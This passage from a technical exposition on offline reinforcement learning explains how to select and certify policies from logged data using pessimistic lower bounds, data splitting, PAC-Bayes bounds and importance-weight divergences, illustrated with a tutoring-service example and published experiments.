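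Upper bounds can also be used to rule out candidates. A can't be the best, because its upper bound is below C's lower bound. D can't be ruled out, because so little is known about it. A divergence limit could exclude D in advance, but the chosen policy would then be guaranteed to be close only to the best of the remaining candidates.

### Why the best candidate's lower bound is enough

A large guaranteed gap does not mean that the choice is bad. Whenever the lower bounds hold, the true shortfall also satisfies

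J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) − L(π*)

The proof takes one line. J(π̂) is at least L(π̂), and L(π̂) is at least L(π*), because π̂ has the highest lower bound.

The right-hand side depends only on how far the best candidate's lower bound is below its true return. If B or C is the best candidate in the example, the shortfall is at most 0.08, the width of their intervals, however little information the log contains about D. The learner can't report this number because the best candidate is unknown.

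Jiang and Xie give this proof for a choice among single actions and point out that it also works with any other candidate in place of the best one. The chosen policy's return is therefore at most J(π) − L(π) below that of any candidate π. Even if D is the best, the learner is guaranteed to do nearly as well as B and C, whose returns can be estimated well from the log.

If each interval is an estimate plus or minus a margin, the shortfall is at most twice the best candidate's margin. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) write in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* that they believe this result was already folklore, but could not find an earlier paper that includes it.

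The result also shows how much data a pessimistic learner needs. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses pessimism for a choice among single actions. The number of logged decisions needed is proportional to a coverage coefficient for the best action, which is roughly the inverse of that action's share of the log. If the best action makes up 1% of the log instead of 10%, the learner needs about ten times as many decisions. Because of the union bound, the number needed also depends on the number of actions, but only logarithmically. The learner doesn't have to know the coefficient.

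### Why the highest estimate is a poor guide

A learner who ignored the intervals and chose the highest estimate would pick D. An inequality by Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, explains why this is risky. Suppose the learner gives every candidate a score S(π) and chooses the one with the highest score, π̂. Then

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ min [ J(π*) − S(π) ] + max [ S(π) − J(π) ]

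where the minimum and maximum are each over all candidates. To prove it, take any candidate π and split the shortfall into three parts:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [ J(π*) − S(π) ] + [ S(π) − S(π̂) ] + [ S(π̂) − J(π̂) ]

The middle part is at most zero, because π̂ has the highest score. The last part is how much the score overestimates π̂, which is at most the largest overestimate of any candidate. The first part can use any π, so the learner may take the one that makes it smallest.

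The minimum term is small if at least one good candidate has a score that is not much too low, while the maximum term is small only if no candidate has a score that is much too high. So underestimating most candidates is harmless, but overestimating one bad candidate can lead the learner to choose it. The inequality can't be improved in general. If two candidates have returns of 0 and 1 and both score 1, a learner who picks the one with return 0 loses exactly 1, which is the most the inequality allows.

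Buckman and colleagues illustrate this with 1,000 actions whose rewards are 0 or 1. The first has an average reward of 0.99, and the log contains 10,000 trials of it. The others have an average reward of 0.01 and one trial each. At least one of these 999 actions almost certainly earned a reward of 1 in its only trial, so its estimated average is 1, while the estimate for the first action is about 0.99. A learner that picks the action with the highest estimate will therefore almost always choose one with an average reward of 0.01, despite having excellent data on the first action.

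With Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over all 1,000 actions, the first action has a lower bound of about 0.97, while the lower bounds of the others are below zero. The pessimistic rule therefore picks the first action. Because no return can exceed 1, this action's return is guaranteed to be within about 0.03 of the best, even though the log contains almost no information about the other actions.

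If each candidate's score is its lower bound and the lower bounds hold, no score is too high, so the maximum term is at most zero. In the minimum term, setting π to the best candidate, π*, then gives J(π*) − L(π*), the earlier result.

Pessimism works because it subtracts more from candidates whose returns are hard to estimate from the log. Subtracting the same amount from every candidate doesn't help. If the learner subtracts 0.3 from every estimate, the maximum term falls by 0.3, the minimum term rises by 0.3, and the choice stays the same.

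Buckman and colleagues argue that many real problems resemble the 1,000-action example because bad policies greatly outnumber good ones and a typical log contains little information about most of them. The policy with the highest estimate is therefore likely to be a bad one whose estimate is too high by chance. Their experiments on four simplified Atari games mostly support this argument. A standard method did well with data from random play but badly with data from a near-optimal player, which contain little information about the alternatives. A pessimistic method, which penalised departures from the behaviour policy, did well with the near-optimal player's data and improved on the player somewhat when the data were more varied. In one game, Freeway, the pessimistic method barely improved on imitation, while the standard method was near-optimal on data with an intermediate amount of randomness.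 Each result is an average of only three runs.

### When pessimism loses

The case for pessimism depends on the log containing good data about a good candidate. Xiao and colleagues show what happens without that assumption. They study a choice among k actions, where the log has nᵢ trials of action i, and consider rules that choose the highest value of

estimate + α / √nᵢ

The rule is pessimistic when α is negative, picks the action with the highest estimate when α is zero, and is optimistic when α is positive, which favours actions with few trials. For a suitable range of α, all these rules have the best possible worst-case expected shortfall, up to logarithmic factors, which is about 1 divided by the square root of the smallest nᵢ. In the worst case, the best action may have very few trials in the log, and no rule can reliably find it.

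No rule is close to the best on every problem either. Xiao and colleagues prove that for any rule, there are problems where its shortfall is arbitrarily many times larger than that of another rule with a good worst case.

Pessimism does well if the log has many trials of at least one good action, which is usually the case when the behaviour policy is competent. Optimism does well if there is a good action and the log has many trials of everything worse, so that the learner can rule those actions out. Such a log requires a behaviour policy that tried the bad actions thoroughly and neglected the good ones.

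In simulations with 100 actions, pessimism did better when the log concentrated on the best or the tenth-best action. Optimism did better when the log had very few trials of the best action, or of the ten best, and many trials of the rest. With two actions, each rule did better on half of the problems. In tests where the well-measured actions were chosen at random, pessimism came to do better on nearly all problems as the number of actions grew.

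Xiao and colleagues also show that pessimism is the right rule in one sense. They measure each problem's difficulty by how hard it would be to estimate the best action's return if the learner knew which action was best. Pessimism's shortfall is at most a logarithmic factor times this difficulty, while optimism and choosing the highest estimate can fall short by far more. This justifies pessimism for a learner who cares most about problems where the best action is easy to evaluate. It is less persuasive for a tutoring service that suspects its current rule rarely gives the most useful help.

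### Replacing a policy already in use

Often the decision is only whether a new policy should replace the current one. Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020), in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, present the Safe Exploration Algorithm, which trains a new policy while the current one keeps running. It deploys the new policy only when its lower bound is at least as high as the current policy's upper bound. If both intervals hold, then

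J(new) ≥ L(new) ≥ U(current) ≥ J(current)

so the replacement can't be worse. If each interval fails with probability at most δ, the probability of deploying a worse policy is at most 2δ. With their setting of δ = 0.05, the guarantee holds with probability 0.90. In the four-candidate example, both B and C could replace A, but D could not.

The failure probability of 2δ applies to a single check. The algorithm checks after every decision, and a union bound over 1,000 checks only limits the failure probability to 2,000δ, which guarantees nothing unless δ is below 1/2,000. Confidence intervals that hold at all times simultaneously would avoid this problem. The proof also doesn't account for the algorithm training the new policy on the same data it uses to compute the bounds.

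In practice the rule was very cautious. Jagerman and colleagues tested it on text classification and on ranking search results, and it never deployed a worse policy. When simulated users clicked almost at random, it never deployed a new ranking policy on any of the three search datasets. The caution was justified on one of them, where a method that experimented freely performed worse than the existing system. On the other two, free experimentation improved the rankings, and the rule missed that improvement.

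A variant that compared the two estimates and ignored the intervals was also safe in every experiment, and it improved faster. Over a million rounds on news articles with accurate feedback, it classified about 322,000 more articles correctly than the original policy would have, compared with 282,000 for the version with bounds. The conditions suited relying on estimates alone, because the new policy started as a copy of the old one and random exploration kept the importance weights bounded, so the result is little evidence about candidates like D.

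Comparing two separate intervals is also stricter than necessary. The learner can bound the improvement directly, as Haddouche and Sakhi's adjusted estimator does. If the current policy is π₀, the learner can apply Bernstein's inequality to the values (w − 1)R, whose expected value is J(π) − J(π₀). These values vary little when the candidate π resembles π₀, so even a small improvement may justify switching to π.

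### Worst-case return and worst-case regret

Many papers call the shortfall from the best candidate "regret". Choosing the policy with the highest lower bound maximises the worst-case return, which is the lowest return the intervals allow. A learner could instead minimise the worst-case regret, an objective that *Policy Learning under Biased Sample Selection* (2023) traces to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951. The two objectives can lead to different choices from the same intervals.

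The proof of the guaranteed gap works for any candidate we choose, not only the one with the highest lower bound. The largest regret the intervals allow for a candidate is therefore the highest upper bound among the other candidates minus its own lower bound.

| Choice | Worst-case return | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| C | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.35 | 0.31 |

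D has the lowest worst-case return but also the lowest worst-case regret. A learner who chooses D can only regret missing the other candidates, which could have earned at most 0.66. D's upper bound is 0.33 above C's, while its lower bound is only 0.23 below C's. The more uncertain of two candidates has the smaller worst-case regret whenever its upper bound exceeds the other's by more than its lower bound falls short.

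Choosing at random can reduce the worst-case regret further. If the service used D for 56% of students and C for the rest, its average return would fall short of the best candidate's by at most 0.18. Jiang and Xie show that mixing two actions with equal worst-case regret can halve that regret. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) finds that randomising can also balance the possible regrets when the data can't show whether a treatment helps or harms. But the mixture of C and D guarantees a return of only 0.45, which is below A's lower bound, so a service that must do no harm would choose C instead.

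If every policy does badly in the worst case, maximising the worst-case return chooses between them by small differences in how badly they fail. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) gives an example in which this rule rejects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, because another policy does better in the worst case. Minimising worst-case regret avoids this if the difference between success and failure is large enough, because regret is small where no policy could have succeeded.

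*Policy Learning under Biased Sample Selection* also considers the worst-case gain over a baseline. With separate intervals, replacing A with another candidate gains at least that candidate's lower bound minus A's upper bound of 0.54, and keeping A gains zero. The choice that maximises the worst-case gain is therefore the candidate with the highest lower bound if that bound exceeds 0.54, and A otherwise. This is essentially Jagerman and colleagues' rule.

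The best choice changes again if the service can try two candidates on real students before settling on one. B and C have the two highest lower bounds, but a service that tries only those could miss D and fall up to 0.41 short of the best candidate. If it tries C and D and keeps the better one, it falls at most 0.05 short. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty*, study this kind of selection and find that ranking policies by their lower bounds does not always give the lowest regret. Their method estimates a probability distribution over the candidates' returns, draws many possible sets of returns from it, and picks the ranking that scores best on average for the user's goal. In their experiments it outperformed ranking by estimates or by lower bounds, but the reliability of its rankings depends on how accurate the estimated distribution is.

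## What goes wrong when the same data is used to search and to certify?

The union bound covers a list of candidates fixed before the learner uses the log. Most learning algorithms instead adjust a policy thousands of times to raise its estimated return, so the log determines which policy they end up with. A confidence bound meant for one policy fixed in advance is then too optimistic, because the search favours policies whose estimates happen to be too high.

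### Why the winner's estimate is too high

Suppose every candidate the tutoring service compares has a return of 0.51, the same as its current rule. Each estimate is unbiased and has a standard error of 0.02, roughly what 10,000 decisions give when d2 is 4. The table assumes the errors are normal and independent.

| Number of candidates | Average of the highest estimate | Probability that the winner's 95% lower bound is above its true return |
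|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.510 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.521 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.541 | 40% |
| 100 | 0.560 | 99% |

With 100 such candidates, the service would almost certainly conclude that the winner beats the current rule, even though none does. Estimates from the same log are usually correlated, which reduces the problem, but a learning algorithm may search far more than 100 policies.

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, point out that people use the term "winner's curse" for two different errors. The selective winner's curse is the chosen candidate's estimate minus its own true return. The global winner's curse is the same estimate minus the best candidate's true return. Subtracting one from the other gives the regret:

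selective − global = J(π*) − J(π̂)

If the chosen candidate has an estimated return of 0.64 and a true return of 0.58, and the best candidate has a true return of 0.61, the selective error is 0.06, and the global error and the regret are both 0.03. The selective error matters to a service that wants to predict how its students will do under the new rule, while the regret matters if it wants to know how much return it lost by not choosing the best candidate.

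A correction can reduce one of these quantities and increase another. Berman and colleagues simulated experiments that randomly assign people to treatments and then pick the treatment with the best average. They tested cross-fitting, which chooses a winner on one half of the data, evaluates it on the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. Cross-fitting removed almost all the bias when the treatments were equally good, but the uncorrected estimate did best when one treatment was clearly better. Picking the winner from all the data always gave the lowest regret.

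Suppose two candidates have true returns that differ by 0.02, and their estimates from the whole log are independent, each with a standard error of 0.02. The learner picks the worse candidate 24% of the time if it compares them on the whole log, and 31% of the time if it compares them on half of it. Holding data back to evaluate the chosen policy reduces the bias in its estimated return, but makes the choice slightly worse.

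### Setting data aside for a single test

The simplest remedy is to choose a policy with one part of the log and compute the lower bound on its return with the rest. Because the second part played no role in the choice, it can be treated as fresh data, and any bound for a single policy applies without correction. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) notes that the analyst needs no special formula and can search as informally as they like.

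The data used for searching and the data used for testing must be completely separate. *StepCOPS* (2026), a method for selecting language-model policies, requires the learner to fix everything before using the test data, including the candidates, the estimated logging probabilities, the thresholds for truncating weights and the tie-breaking rule. It also never splits a trajectory (a whole sequence of situations, actions and rewards) across parts of the data.

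High Confidence Policy Improvement, the 2015 algorithm of Thomas and colleagues, puts one fifth of the trajectories in the search set and the rest in the test set. It then works in three steps:

1. For each policy it considers, it uses the search set to predict the lower bound that the test will give, allowing for the number of trajectories in the test set.
2. If it predicts that some policies will reach the required level ρ, it picks the one with the highest estimated return. Otherwise, it picks the one with the highest predicted lower bound.
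3. It computes the actual lower bound of this one candidate on the test set. If the bound is at least ρ, it returns the policy, and if not, it returns "No Solution Found".

Because only one policy is tested, the probability of outputting a policy whose expected return is below ρ is at most δ without a union bound.

In the running example, testing on 8,000 of the 10,000 decisions raises Bernstein's margin from 0.050 to 0.056, while a union bound over 1,000 candidates would raise it to 0.092. The split harms the search more than the test. With only 2,000 decisions to search on, the standard error of each estimate is 0.045 instead of 0.02, so the learner is more likely to pick a mediocre policy. With very little data, the algorithm tends to pick a policy that looks certain to pass the test but then fails it. Thomas and colleagues reduce this overfitting by searching only among mixtures of the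 initial policy and a new one.

The test set can also contain no relevant data. *Inference conditional on selection* gives a case where the only measurement of the selected quantity is in the search set. Similarly, if a service has logged very few videos and they are all in the search set, a policy that mostly shows videos can't pass the test, however good it is.

*Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (2026) compares splitting the data in half with a new method, using small decision trees as policies. In simulations with 250 runs per setting, both approaches gave 95% intervals with about the right coverage as long as the experiment kept exploring enough, and the new method's intervals were narrower.

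### What the 2015 experiments found

Thomas and colleagues tested their algorithm on the hill-climbing car, a four-by-four grid that an agent has to cross, and a simulation of targeted advertising that used data from a Fortune 20 company. They set δ to 0.05 and ρ to an estimate of the initial policy's return. They compared three lower bounds: the truncated bound, Student's t and the BCa bootstrap.

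For the car, the truncated bound never led to a new policy with 50 trajectories. It produced improvements with 900 trajectories, or with 400 when the search was limited to mixtures. Student's t needed less data, and BCa needed the least. With 5,000 trajectories, all three found an optimal policy.

They also ran the procedure repeatedly, using the best accepted policy to collect more data. In the version with a proof, the algorithm discards its test data each time it accepts a new policy. The chance of accepting a bad policy is then at most δ in each round, but the chance of accepting at least one over k rounds can add up to kδ.

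A second version keeps the old test data, so the test set grows with every round. The proof then fails even for a single round. If a policy passes partly because the test trajectories overestimated its return by chance, the algorithm runs that policy to collect new search data and uses this data to find the next candidate. The old test trajectories have then influenced the choice of a candidate they are also used to test, so the weighted returns are no longer unbiased estimates of that candidate's return.

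Thomas and colleagues still recommend this version, arguing that the influence is weak and that the truncated bound is cautious enough to more than offset it. With BCa, this version could guarantee improvements after as few as 50 trajectories. After 200 trajectories with the car, it reached average returns between 0.70 and 0.86 with Student's t or BCa, while a single batch of the same size gave about 0.6. Its later data came from better policies, which made still better policies easier to evaluate.

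They then measured how often the algorithm wrongly declared a policy safe. It made no such errors on the grid or in the advertising simulation, and its error rate for the car was below 0.6% with every bound, compared with the 5% allowed. The advertising results are weak evidence because they come from only ten runs per method. The other two problems had 100 runs each, and their low error rates suggest that reusing the test data did little harm there. Without a proof, however, the harm could be greater on other problems.

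A learner with a fixed log may try another candidate after returning "No Solution Found". If the only feedback from the test is that the candidate failed, the next candidate still depends on the search data alone, so the learner can plan for ten attempts and test each with failure probability δ/10. But if it uses the test estimates to pick the next candidate, the test set becomes search data, and dividing δ by the number of attempts no longer preserves the guarantee.

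### Bounding every policy in a class at once

A learner can use the whole log both to search and to certify if its bounds hold for every policy the search could return. A union bound achieves this for a finite list of policies, but a neural network can represent infinitely many, some of which overfit the log.

Suppose the service chose among its three kinds of help with equal probability, and half the students scored 1 and the other half 0. A flexible enough rule could choose the logged action for every student who scored 1 and a different action for everyone else. Each match has a weight of 3, so the rule's estimated return is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, which is impossible because no student can score above 1. On new students, the rule might do no better than choosing at random.

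PAC-Bayes bounds replace the number of candidates with a measure of how far the learner's final distribution over decision rules is from its initial one. Before seeing the log, the learner fixes a prior P, a probability distribution over rules that each pick one action in every situation. It then uses the log to choose another distribution, Q. The policy π_Q draws a rule from Q for each decision and follows it, so its return is the average of the rules' returns, weighted by Q.

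The price of the search is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from P to Q:

KL(Q‖P) = average, over rules θ drawn from Q, of ln( Q(θ) / P(θ) )

If P gives K rules equal probability and Q always picks the same one, the divergence is ln K, which is what a union bound over K candidates adds to ln(1/δ). If Q stays close to P, the divergence is small, even with infinitely many rules.

The proof for logarithmic smoothing extends to this setting. For a single rule θ, it used a product over all logged decisions. Dividing that product by its expected value gives a quantity M(θ) whose expected value is 1. Since P doesn't depend on the log, the average of M(θ) under P also has expected value 1, and Markov's inequality says that this average is at most 1/δ, except with probability δ. A standard inequality, which holds for every Q at once, then connects P and Q:

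average of ln M(θ) under Q ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln( average of M(θ) under P )

Putting these together, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

J(π_Q) ≥ Ĵ_λ(Q) − ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) ) / (λn)

where Ĵ_λ(Q) is the smoothed estimate averaged over rules drawn from Q. The learner may therefore study the log as much as it likes before choosing Q. In the running example, with λ = 0.01, each unit of divergence lowers the bound by 0.01.

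Sakhi, Alquier and Chopin (2023), in *PAC-Bayesian Offline Contextual Bandits With Guarantees*, derive PAC-Bayesian bounds for estimators that replace very small logging probabilities with a minimum value. They centre the prior on the behaviour policy's parameters, so the penalty grows as the new policy moves away from the behaviour policy. They deploy the new policy only if its guaranteed return is higher than the behaviour policy's return, and otherwise keep collecting data.

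To test this, they turned four labelled datasets into one-step decision problems in which a correct label earns a reward of 1. They trained the behaviour policy on 5% of the training data and left that 5% out of the log so that the prior wouldn't depend on the log. They also varied the behaviour policy from uniformly random to sharply peaked.

An older PAC-Bayes bound never guaranteed an improvement in these tests. A tighter one did in most settings, but sometimes failed to on two of the datasets when the behaviour policy was sharply peaked. Another bound guaranteed an improvement in every setting. It subtracts 1/2 from every reward before weighting and adds it back afterwards, which roughly halves the part of the margin that depends on the weights. Bounds that gave better guarantees also led to policies with better true returns.

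Sakhi and colleagues treat the behaviour policy's return as known, although the learner has to estimate it from the log. The estimation error is small when the log is large, but a strict guarantee would have to account for it. They also criticise methods that tune the penalty on held-out data. This tuning relies on the same noisy estimates that the penalty was meant to guard against.

### Pruning the candidates with added noise

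A union bound over thousands of candidates is looser than it needs to be if most of them are plainly bad. The learner could discard those first and correct only for the rest, but it would then be using the same log both to select candidates and to certify them. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) handles this reuse by adding random noise to the pruning step.

They use a definition from differential privacy, a field that studies how to publish statistics without revealing individual records. A selection procedure is ε-stable if replacing one record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. A stable procedure can't fit the accidents of a particular log very closely. If ε = γ/√n, the bounds remain valid after selection as long as the learner computes them with a smaller failure probability,

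δ′ = (δ − β) × exp( −γ²/2 − γ √( ln(2/β) / 2 ) )

where β can be any number between 0 and δ. With δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.1, the best choice of β gives a δ′ of about 0.08, so the correction is mild.

The algorithm takes the candidates one at a time. It computes a lower bound on each candidate's improvement over the baseline, adds noise, and keeps the candidate if the result exceeds a noisy threshold near zero. The noise is large enough to mask the effect of any single record, and it shrinks as the log grows. After keeping a set number of candidates, the algorithm stops and recomputes their bounds without noise, using a union bound over only those candidates. It returns the passing candidate with the highest estimated return, or the baseline if none pass.

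Cho and colleagues applied this to text-message notifications at a large technology company. A new policy had to increase user retention without raising message costs by more than 50%. They had 2,949 candidate policies and about 13,000 observations that they had not used to build them. Keeping at most ten candidates makes the margins nearly 30% narrower than those from a union bound over the full list.

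The failure probability was set to 0.1, and 300 simulations were run by resampling the observations. With 12,000 observations and finite-sample bounds, noisy pruning found an acceptable policy in 99.3% of runs, while data splitting and the full union bound each found one in at most 34%. Noisy pruning never returned an unacceptable policy. Data splitting returned one in up to 44% of the cases where it returned a new policy, but only with 500 observations or fewer and bounds that assume large samples. Splitting makes such bounds riskier because it leaves even fewer observations for the test.

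Noisy pruning's advantage depends on having many candidates and effects that are small compared with the noise. In an artificial problem with larger effects, 1,000 observations and between 500 and 2,500 candidates, it found an acceptable policy in only about 20% of runs. The full union bound succeeded in 54% to 63% of runs, and searching on a quarter of the data and testing on the rest succeeded in 47% to 51%.

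### Choosing a policy that will pass the test

Data splitting prevents a false claim of improvement, but it doesn't help the learner find a policy whose improvement the test can detect. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, account for the later test during the search. They train a model to predict outcomes and use it to calculate each policy's expected improvement over the behaviour policy and its expected z-score, which is that improvement divided by its standard error in the test.

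The policy with the highest expected improvement gives each person the treatment with the best predicted outcome. The policy with the highest expected z-score makes smaller changes, shifting probability towards better treatments for everyone who could benefit, and shifting more where the predicted benefit is large and the outcomes vary little. The user picks from a range of policies between these two, in which a higher expected improvement always means a lower expected z-score. These policies generally choose treatments at random for some or all people, because this keeps the importance weights small.

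Bastani and colleagues checked a model's predictions against separate test data from a trial of 22 text messages encouraging pharmacy patients to get a flu vaccine. They used about 475,000 patients for training and 203,000 for testing. The model predicted that always picking the message with the best prediction would increase the vaccination rate by 20%. On the test data, the increase was only 3.5%, which was not statistically significant.

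One of the inference-aware policies, which chose a message at random for about half of the patients, had about the same measured increase, but it was significant at the 95% level. Another, which chose at random for every patient, had about half that increase, significant at the 99% level. Bastani and colleagues appear to have singled out these two policies by their test results. A user who did the same would be selecting on the test data again, so the user has to choose the policy before the test.

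They also simulated assigning refugees to places where they might find work. When location made no difference to anyone's employment, the model still predicted very large gains, but no inference-aware policy passed the test. When location mattered slightly, the policy with the best predicted results still failed, while inference-aware policies with similar gains passed at the 99% level.

### Abstaining where the data cannot decide

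*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lets a policy abstain from choosing between two treatments for some people. When it abstains, it receives the average outcome of the two treatments plus a small bonus p.

Their algorithm uses one half of the data to find the policy with the highest estimated return and all the policies whose estimates are almost as high. It makes each of these other policies abstain wherever they disagree with the top one. It then uses the other half of the data to pick the best of the modified policies.

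With high probability, the chosen policy's shortfall from the best policy in the original class is at most proportional to 1/(pn), up to a logarithmic factor. Without the bonus, it is in general proportional to 1/√n. Halving the bound takes about twice as much data with the bonus and four times as much without it. The improvement comes from people for whom the two treatments are nearly equal. Learning which treatment is better for them takes a lot of data, but a policy that can abstain receives the bonus instead. However, the faster rate counts the bonus as part of the return, which makes sense only if deferring the decision is worth that much, for example because an expert takes over.

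A second version replaces each abstention with the baseline's choice. Sawarni and colleagues run the algorithm with five bonuses from 0 to 0.2 and test each resulting policy on separate data, with failure probability δ/5 per test. They return the first policy whose improvement has a lower bound above zero. In more than 2,000 simulated runs, they returned a policy worse than the baseline at most 5% of the time, as intended. With 1,000 or more observations, this version found improvements more often than High Confidence Policy Improvement. With 500 or fewer, testing the policy with the highest estimate worked better.

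### Better than the baseline, or close to the best?

Most of these methods certify improvement on a baseline, and only some say anything about the best policy in the class.

| Method | What it certifies | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One test on held-out data (Thomas and colleagues) | The return reaches a required level | Less data for the search |
| PAC-Bayes (Sakhi and colleagues) | A lower bound for every policy in the class | A wider margin further from the prior |
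| Noisy pruning (Cho and colleagues) | Every chosen outcome meets its limit relative to the baseline | Noise can discard good candidates |
| Inference-aware search (Bastani and colleagues) | Improvement on the behaviour policy | Some expected improvement |
| Abstention with a bonus (Sawarni and colleagues) | Near-optimality, counting the bonus | Some decisions left to someone else |
| Abstention with the baseline as fallback (Sawarni and colleagues) | Improvement on the baseline | Several tests to correct for |

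PAC-Bayes also limits how far the chosen policy can fall short of the best one. Its lower bounds hold simultaneously for all policies, so if a learner picks the policy with the highest bound, the shortfall is at most J(π*) − L(π*), the gap between the best policy's return and its lower bound. The same is true for a finite list of policies.

To guarantee a limit on the gap between its chosen policy's return and the best return in the class, the learner also needs upper bounds, but these need no correction for the search. As with a finite list, only the best policy's upper bound has to hold, so each can have failure probability δ/2. A learner that tests one policy on held-out data can therefore bound the gap by subtracting that policy's lower bound from the highest upper bound in the class, even if the class is infinite.

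The result is useful only if the class is limited. A rich class contains rules like the one that matched every successful student and had an estimated return of 1.5, so the highest upper bound in the class is at least 1. If the tested policy has a lower bound of 0.56, the service learns only that the policy is within 0.44 of the best, which already follows from that lower bound because no return exceeds 1.

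## Why restrict the candidates to policies close to the behaviour policy?

The guaranteed gap depends on the highest upper bound among the candidates, so a single policy with very little relevant data in the log can make the gap too large to be useful. Restricting the candidates to policies close to the behaviour policy π₀ keeps such policies out. Every remaining candidate then has a fairly narrow interval, so the guaranteed gap in return between the chosen policy and the best candidate is fairly small. The guarantee does not cover the excluded policies, and one of those may be much better.

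### Measuring how far a candidate is from the behaviour policy

A divergence between two probability distributions is a number that is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise. Several common divergences are averages of a function of the importance weight w over the situations and actions that π₀ produces. The weights average 1 if there are no gaps in coverage, so these divergences measure how widely the weights spread around 1.

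Total variation is the average of |w − 1|/2, the KL divergence is the average of w ln w, and the chi-squared divergence is the average of (w − 1)². Expanding the square shows that the chi-squared divergence equals d2 − 1. The Rényi divergence is a family with an adjustable order α:

D_α(π‖π₀) = ln( average of w^α ) / (α − 1)

The Rényi divergence of order α equals ln d2 when α = 2. It approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1, and the logarithm of the largest weight as α goes to infinity.

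The table shows these measures for the candidate that raises the share of worked examples from 0.2 to 0.6. This candidate's weights are 0.6, 3 and 1/3.

| Divergence | Value | What a cap on it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.40 | The difference in return from π₀ |
| KL | 0.40 | The average log weight under the candidate |
| Chi-squared | 1.01 | The variance of the weights |
| Rényi, order 2 | 0.70 | The second moment of the weights, d2 |
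| Rényi, infinite order | 1.10 | The largest weight |

If rewards are between 0 and 1, a candidate's return differs from that of the behaviour policy π₀ by at most the total variation distance between the two policies. A candidate within a distance of 0.05 can therefore improve on π₀ by at most 0.05.

The Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises, so a cap on the largest weight also caps d2 and the KL divergence. Jiang and Xie note that d2 is at most the largest weight. This holds because w² is at most w times the largest weight, and the weights average 1. In the example, d2 is 2.01 and the largest weight is 3.

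A cap on d2 does not limit the largest weight in the same way. Suppose a hospital ward's policy π₀ draws each insulin dose from a normal distribution, and a candidate uses the same mean with a standard deviation 20% larger. The weights have no upper limit, because the more extreme a dose is, the more likely it is under the candidate relative to π₀. But extreme doses are so rare that d2 is only 1.11. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* gives this as a reason for working with d2, since a cap on the largest weight would rule out any increase in the variance of the doses. d2 is also infinite if the candidate's variance is at least twice that of π₀.

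### Effective sample size

The second moment limits the variance of the estimate. A single weighted reward has variance at most d2, so the average of n independent ones has variance at most d2/n. For direct trials of the candidate, all the weights are 1 and the limit is 1/n. The log's effective sample size is therefore n/d2, meaning it is roughly equivalent to that many direct trials. For the candidate in the table, 10,000 logged decisions are equivalent to about 4,970 direct trials.

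Many programs estimate the effective sample size from the logged weights, as (Σw)² / Σw². This estimate can be badly wrong in the cases where a warning is needed. In the earlier example where π₀ showed a video once in 10,000 decisions and the candidate showed one half the time, about 37% of logs contain no videos. The weights in such a log are all equal, so the formula gives an effective sample size of 10,000. The true d2 is about 2,500, which gives an effective sample size of only four. When π₀ is known, the program can avoid this error by summing π(a | x)² / π₀(a | x) over all actions, including those missing from the log, and averaging the result over the logged contexts.

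A cleverer estimator can't remove the dependence on d2 in general. Metelli, Russo and Restelli, in *Minimax off-policy evaluation and learning with subgaussian and differentiable importance weighting* (2025), prove that for any estimator there are problems where, with probability at least δ, the error is at least

√( d2 ln(1/δ) / (6n) )

for rewards between −1 and 1. The result assumes that d2 is at least 3, δ is below 1/4 and n is not too small. The proof uses an outcome so rare under π₀ that it is missing from the log with probability 2δ. Its reward could be positive or negative, and a log without it looks the same in both cases, so the estimator must be wrong in at least one of them. A learner can do better only with further assumptions, such as a model that predicts the rewards of rare actions from those of common ones.

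### A lower bound that needs only d2

*Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* derives its lower bound from Cantelli's inequality. For any random quantity with variance V, the probability that it exceeds its mean by t or more is at most V / (V + t²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives

t = √( V(1 − δ) / δ )

The quantity here is the weighted estimate X̄, whose mean is J(π) and whose variance is at most d2/n. So, with probability at least 1 − δ,

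J(π) ≥ X̄ − √( (1 − δ) d2 / (δn) )

The bound holds when decisions are independent, rewards are at most 1 in absolute value and d2 is finite. The weights don't have to be bounded, so it also applies to the insulin example. With 10,000 decisions, d2 = 4 and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.087, compared with 0.050 for Bernstein's inequality when the largest weight is 10.

A union bound divides δ by the number of candidates. Cantelli's penalty grows like 1/√δ, so it becomes large when there are many candidates, while Bernstein's depends on δ only through a logarithm. The table gives the penalties when all the lower bounds must hold together with probability 0.95.

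| Candidates | Cantelli, d2 = 4 | Bernstein, d2 = 4 and weights up to 10 | Corrected weights, d2 = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.087 | 0.050 | 0.114 |
| 10 | 0.282 | 0.067 | 0.152 |
| 100 | 0.894 | 0.081 | 0.182 |

With 100 candidates, Cantelli's bound is useless because the plain weighted average can be far too high, not because the proof is loose. Suppose π₀ takes some action with probability 0.00000005 and a candidate takes it with probability 0.00039. The candidate's d2 is only about 4, but the action's weight is 7,800. If the action appears once in 10,000 decisions and earns a reward of 1, it adds 0.78 to the estimate. That happens in about one log in 2,000. If each of the 100 candidates gives this higher probability to a different rare action, at least one estimate is inflated this way in about 5% of logs, and a learner that picks the highest estimate will choose that candidate.

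Metelli and colleagues prove that both plain and self-normalised weights have this weakness. Their remedy is to shrink the large weights smoothly. One version replaces w with

w / (1 − λ + λw)

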